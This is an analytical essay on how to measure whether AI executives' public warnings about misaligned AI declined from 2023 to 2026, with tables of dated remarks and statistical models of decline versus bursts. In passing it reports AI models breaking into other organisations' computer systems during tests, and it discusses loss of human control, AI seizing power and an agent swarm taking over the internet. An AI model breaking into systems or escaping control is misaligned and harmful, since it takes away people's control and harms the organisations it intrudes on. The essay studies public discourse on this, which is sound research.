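If even one AI executive clearly warned about misaligned AI as often in 2025 as in 2023, the claim that they had all stopped would be false. A decline in one speaker is much weaker evidence of a general decline. If the share of Altman's appearances that included such a warning fell from 40 to 20 per cent, while the shares for Amodei, Hassabis and Musk stayed the same, the average across the four would drop by only 5 percentage points. A 20-point rise for any one of the others would cancel that drop.

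The comparison is also subject to selection bias. Altman attracts this kind of study because Lovely and others had already noticed him sounding milder, and someone chosen for seeming to change is more likely than other executives to show a change.

Matched pairs for all four men would be fairer, but even if all four rates fell, the result would just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. If each man's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall one time in 16, or about 6 per cent. With a fifth man, the chance of every rate falling would be about 3 per cent, which would pass. Each pair would need its own setting. Amodei's could begin with his testimony to Congress in July 2023. For Hassabis and Musk, a conference or programme that invited them back would make more sense.

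## Choosing an end date: the warnings of 2025 and 2026

Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025 would be a convenient place to end a series showing decline, but sixteen months later he publicly agreed with Amodei that AI companies needed to slow down. Two researchers could code every remark identically and still disagree about whether warnings had declined if one stopped counting in 2025 and the other in late 2026.

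### From 2025 to August 2026

Hassabis was warning about AI systems themselves in the first half of 2025, while others were noticing Altman's optimism. The Future of Life Institute records that he thought AGI was only a "handful of years away", called deception "incredibly dangerous" and wanted security institutes to investigate it. He apparently meant AI deceiving its overseers, but he could have meant people using AI to deceive each other, so a coder should check the recording.

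Altman had not dropped the subject either. He spoke of "three scary categories" of danger, which Gomez lists in *AI's Three Dark Paths*. The first is a bad actor getting superintelligence before anyone can defend against it, and the second is losing control of AI. Altman appears to have said this in July 2025, about two months after the Senate hearing.

In November 2025 Musk explained his prediction that AI would end up in charge by saying he found it hard to imagine humans being in charge if AI vastly exceeded all human intelligence combined. The same month, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. This language is stronger than anything in Altman's written testimony six months earlier, but it comes from a company text rather than an executive's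 own statement.

In December 2025, a quieter month, Altman talked on *The Tonight Show* about how fast ChatGPT had changed the world and how people could misuse it (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. The dangers he described included AI itself seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals making bioweapons, according to Semafor. He complained that public discussion had swung from doom to opportunity, and wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

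By June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were calling for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The coder has to check the speaker's reason for wanting to slow down before counting such a call as misalignment talk.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Even after these disclosures, not all of Altman's worries were about misalignment. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) makes clear that his concern was a handful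 of companies or people controlling AI.

| Date | Speaker | Danger | Cause | Stance | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Hassabis | deception | misalignment | asserts | unclear |
| July 2025 | Altman | bad actors, loss of control | both | asserts | unclear |
| November 2025 | Musk | AI in charge | none (borderline) | acknowledges | unclear |
| December 2025 | Altman | misuse, speed of change | misuse | acknowledges | unclear |
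| January 2026 | Amodei | AI seizing power, repression, bioweapons | both | asserts | volunteered |
| August 2026 | Altman | power in too few hands | none | asserts | unclear |

### From September to December 2026

Amodei gave his most specific warning on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Anthropic was not pausing its own work. The company's first step was to give outside safety evaluators permanent access like that of employees.

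A coder would record the passage as a volunteered assertion of misalignment. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it gives a cause and a date, but the damage it describes falls far short of extinction.

Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also promised to give evaluators similar access. Altman named no danger in those words, though they sound like a warning about misaligned AI when read next to Amodei's essay. He came closer a few days later when, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), he acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", but the quoted phrase gives no cause.

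Musk joined in by pointing to his 2014 post comparing AI with nuclear weapons. This counts as a new statement from September 2026, unlike a journalist's reprint, because Musk himself chose to repeat it.

On 23 September both Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, and their warnings there about losing control meet the narrow definition.

Interviewers were also asking about the danger more directly. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, interviewed Altman for a podcast that Fortune promoted with the words "Losing Control of AI?". Any warning he gave there was probably prompted, so September's total overstates how much more willing he had become to raise the subject himself.

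The warnings lasted into late November. Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Only an accidental loss of control clearly counts as misalignment talk, because people could also hand over control deliberately.

A week later Amodei wrote that people should never "surrender human free will" to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei was rejecting an Axios report about a debate over giving superintelligent systems some power to make decisions. He was denying that he held a view about who should govern, although the headline sounds like a warning about rogue AI.

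On 30 November both men published new proposals. Altman wanted to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence could get, because "we must ensure that people remain in control of the future". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted labs to agree on the limits and add safeguards before each increase. Altman's wording was almost the same as in August, so a keyword search would treat the two remarks alike, but this time he was worried about superintelligence itself.

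Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and was concerned that AI might soon build better versions of itself without people. He wrote that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) covers both texts.

| Date | Speaker | Cause | Stance | Prompting |
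|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei, essay | misalignment | asserts | volunteered |
| 12 September | Altman, reply on X | none | acknowledges | unclear |
| Mid-September | Altman, "very badly" | none | acknowledges | unclear |
| Mid-September | Musk, 2014 post | none | asserts | unclear |
| 23 September | Amodei, United Nations | misalignment | asserts | volunteered |
| 23 September | Altman, United Nations | misalignment | asserts | volunteered |
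| 18 November | Altman, interview | misalignment | acknowledges | unclear |
| 25 November | Amodei, "free will" | none | not applicable | prompted |
| 30 November | Altman, post | misalignment | asserts | volunteered |
| 30 November | Amodei, essay | both | asserts | volunteered |

Six of these ten remarks meet the narrow definition, three by Altman and three by Amodei. That proportion doesn't show how often their remarks meet the definition, because these are remarks that made the news. Hassabis is missing from the table, so the autumn's warnings are much better evidence about Altman and Amodei than about AI executives in general.

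### Executives and their staff

Much of the alarm in 2026 came from employees. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This describes loss of control without using the word "extinction", whereas the 2023 statement used the word but didn't mention loss of control. The narrow definition therefore includes only the 2026 signatures, while a search for "extinction" finds only those from 2023.

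Hardly any of the signatories were executives. On the version of the site with 1,171 signatures, about 11 of the first 20 names belong to founders or chief officers, including Pachocki and several Anthropic co-founders. Those 11 are about 1 per cent of all signatories, though a few more executives may appear further down. Amodei is the only one of the four main executives among the first 20. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and spoke of a "need to pace" AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

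The letter also shows why it is risky to group statements by company. A copy of the list from 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 533 of whom worked for Anthropic. Those signatures would count as 533 warnings from Anthropic in a day, but only one came from its chief executive. The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026), so a study of when people spoke needs a date for each signature.

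Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had both signed the letter before they became famous over Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hubinger backed him and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. These warnings are among the clearest of the year, but they came from staff rather than executives.

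Coxon's post also reached far more people than earlier ones. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, it had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million in two days for one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, partly because the public had turned against data centres. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim becomes more believable because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A study of executives' speech should leave out Coxon's post, although a study of what the public heard would have to include it.

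Mixing executives and employees in one sample creates a composition effect. Suppose four executives each make 25 remarks about AI in August and 25 in September, and 5 of each executive's remarks in each month are misalignment warnings. Their rate is 20 per cent in both months. If the September sample also includes 60 remarks by employees, 45 of them warnings, the overall rate rises to 65 out of 160, or 41 per cent, although the executives' own rate has not changed. If the employees then stop making remarks, the overall rate falls back to 20 per cent, which looks like a decline.

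Appointments can have the same effect. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board that week. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". A study that counted board members as executives would record a new warning from OpenAI's leadership, partly because someone already worried had joined it.

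Pachocki is harder to classify. His statements count because he is a top officer. In early September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the post. But he became chief scientist only in 2024, after Ilya Sutskever left, so a panel of people who were executives by 2023 should list him separately. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) called his remarks consistent with "broader doomsaying" by AI executives, but its examples were predictions about jobs.

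Staff pressure can't explain all of the executives' warnings, because some came before it. *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) described Altman as sounding a "sobering siren" on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned.

### A steady decline or bursts after events

A steady decline would mean executives warned a little less each month after spring 2023. If they warned in bursts, the rate would jump after a major event and then fall back to its usual level. The first burst would have followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the second would have followed the July 2026 incidents and September's resignation.

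The burst model can be written as

rate = usual level + jump × 2^(−m/h)

where m is the number of months since the event and h is how many months the extra warnings take to halve. Suppose the usual level is 10 per cent of appearances, the jump is 40 points and h is 3. Nineteen months after May 2023, in December 2024, the rate is 10.5 per cent. A steady decline of about 8 per cent a month gives the same figure.

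| Invented rates | May 2023 | November 2023 | December 2024 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 50% | 31% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Bursts | 50% | 20% | 10.5% | 10% | 50% |

The last burst figure assumes a second jump of the same size that month. Comparing only May 2023 with December 2024 can't distinguish the models, but including September 2026 easily does, and the warnings actually made that month are very hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

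Quiet months are a better test of whether anything else changed. If warnings declined steadily, each quiet period should have fewer than the one before, and executives should have said almost nothing about misaligned AI by early 2026. Under the burst model, the rates in late 2024 and early 2026 should be about the same, and close to the level before ChatGPT. The two patterns can also occur together. If the usual rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent while events still caused large bursts, executives would be warning less in ordinary times, but this would be hard to see from September's headlines.

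Researchers need to choose the quiet months from a list of events before looking at what executives said. Otherwise they might call a month quiet because no executive gave a warning that month, and then report as a finding that quiet months contain few warnings. The list should also exclude open letters that executives helped to write, because those letters are part of the talk being measured.

The evidence from the quieter months fits neither model perfectly. Altman's *Tonight Show* appearance contained no reported warning about misalignment, which is consistent with both models. But Amodei wrote his January essay six months before the July incidents. In it he described a peak of worry and a backlash, which sounds like the burst model as an account of public debate, but he himself was warning after such worry had gone out of fashion.

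Altman and Amodei may follow different patterns, and an average of the two would describe neither well. Altman warned in early 2023, sounded reassuring in late 2024, and warned repeatedly in autumn 2026, which looks like two bursts of warnings with at least one exception in July 2025. Amodei's record is steadier, with warnings or high estimates of risk in November 2024, September 2025 and January 2026.

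It is too early to say whether the second burst has ended. With the invented figures above, the rate would still be about 32 per cent at the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. Executives also had new reasons to talk about powerful AI in November. Landymore mentions a spate of hacks, major technology outages and the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Data from a few uneventful months in 2027 would be much more informative.

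### What three end dates would show

| Last month counted | Latest evidence | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Altman plays down an AI takeover, and Amodei has recently declined to give a p(doom) | both had softened |
| May 2025 | Altman warns senators about too much regulation, while Hassabis worries about deception | Altman had softened, but Hassabis had not |
| November 2026 | Altman and Amodei both volunteer warnings about control | any softening had ended, at least for now |

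The first conclusion was reasonable when Lovely drew it about Altman in December 2024. It becomes wrong only if someone uses it to describe late 2026. The May 2025 version is the easiest to overturn, because it relies on a hearing about winning an AI race and stops about two months before Altman spoke of "scary categories".

Ending in autumn 2026 has the opposite problem, because a series that ends at a peak tends to show a rise, just as one that starts at a peak tends to show a fall. Grouping the data by calendar year can obscure the peak. If an executive's rate were 15 per cent from January to August and 50 per cent from September to December, with equally many appearances each month, the figure for 2026 would be about 27 per cent, which describes neither part of the year.

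A fairer approach compares the loud period of spring 2023 with that of autumn 2026, and the quiet months of 2024 to early 2026 with 2019 to 2022. Altman's warnings about control seem to have been at least as explicit in autumn 2026 as in spring 2023. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he came closest to the subject when he mentioned a test for whether models can copy themselves and escape. In November 2026 he proposed, unprompted, limits on superintelligence so that people would stay in control. The warnings in the quiet periods have not yet been counted.

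### Whether the 2026 warnings served the companies

Many people doubted the motives behind these warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited experts and former government evaluators who said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Elections were approaching, and both companies stood to gain from stock-market listings. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk drew attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

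Even if the critics are right about all of this, the number of warnings stays the same, because an executive who warns of misaligned AI only to impress investors has still warned of it.

A researcher who removed suspect warnings would also have to judge every earlier one. Altman's 2023 call for licensing, for example, could also have served OpenAI's interests. Discounting the 2026 warnings as marketing while taking those of 2023 at face value would by itself produce a measured decline.

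Executives' motives matter for forecasting. If they were warning mainly to influence elections or share sales, the warnings should fade once those are over, even if the technology is no safer. The list of events should therefore include the dates of elections and share sales, along with the security incidents and resignations.
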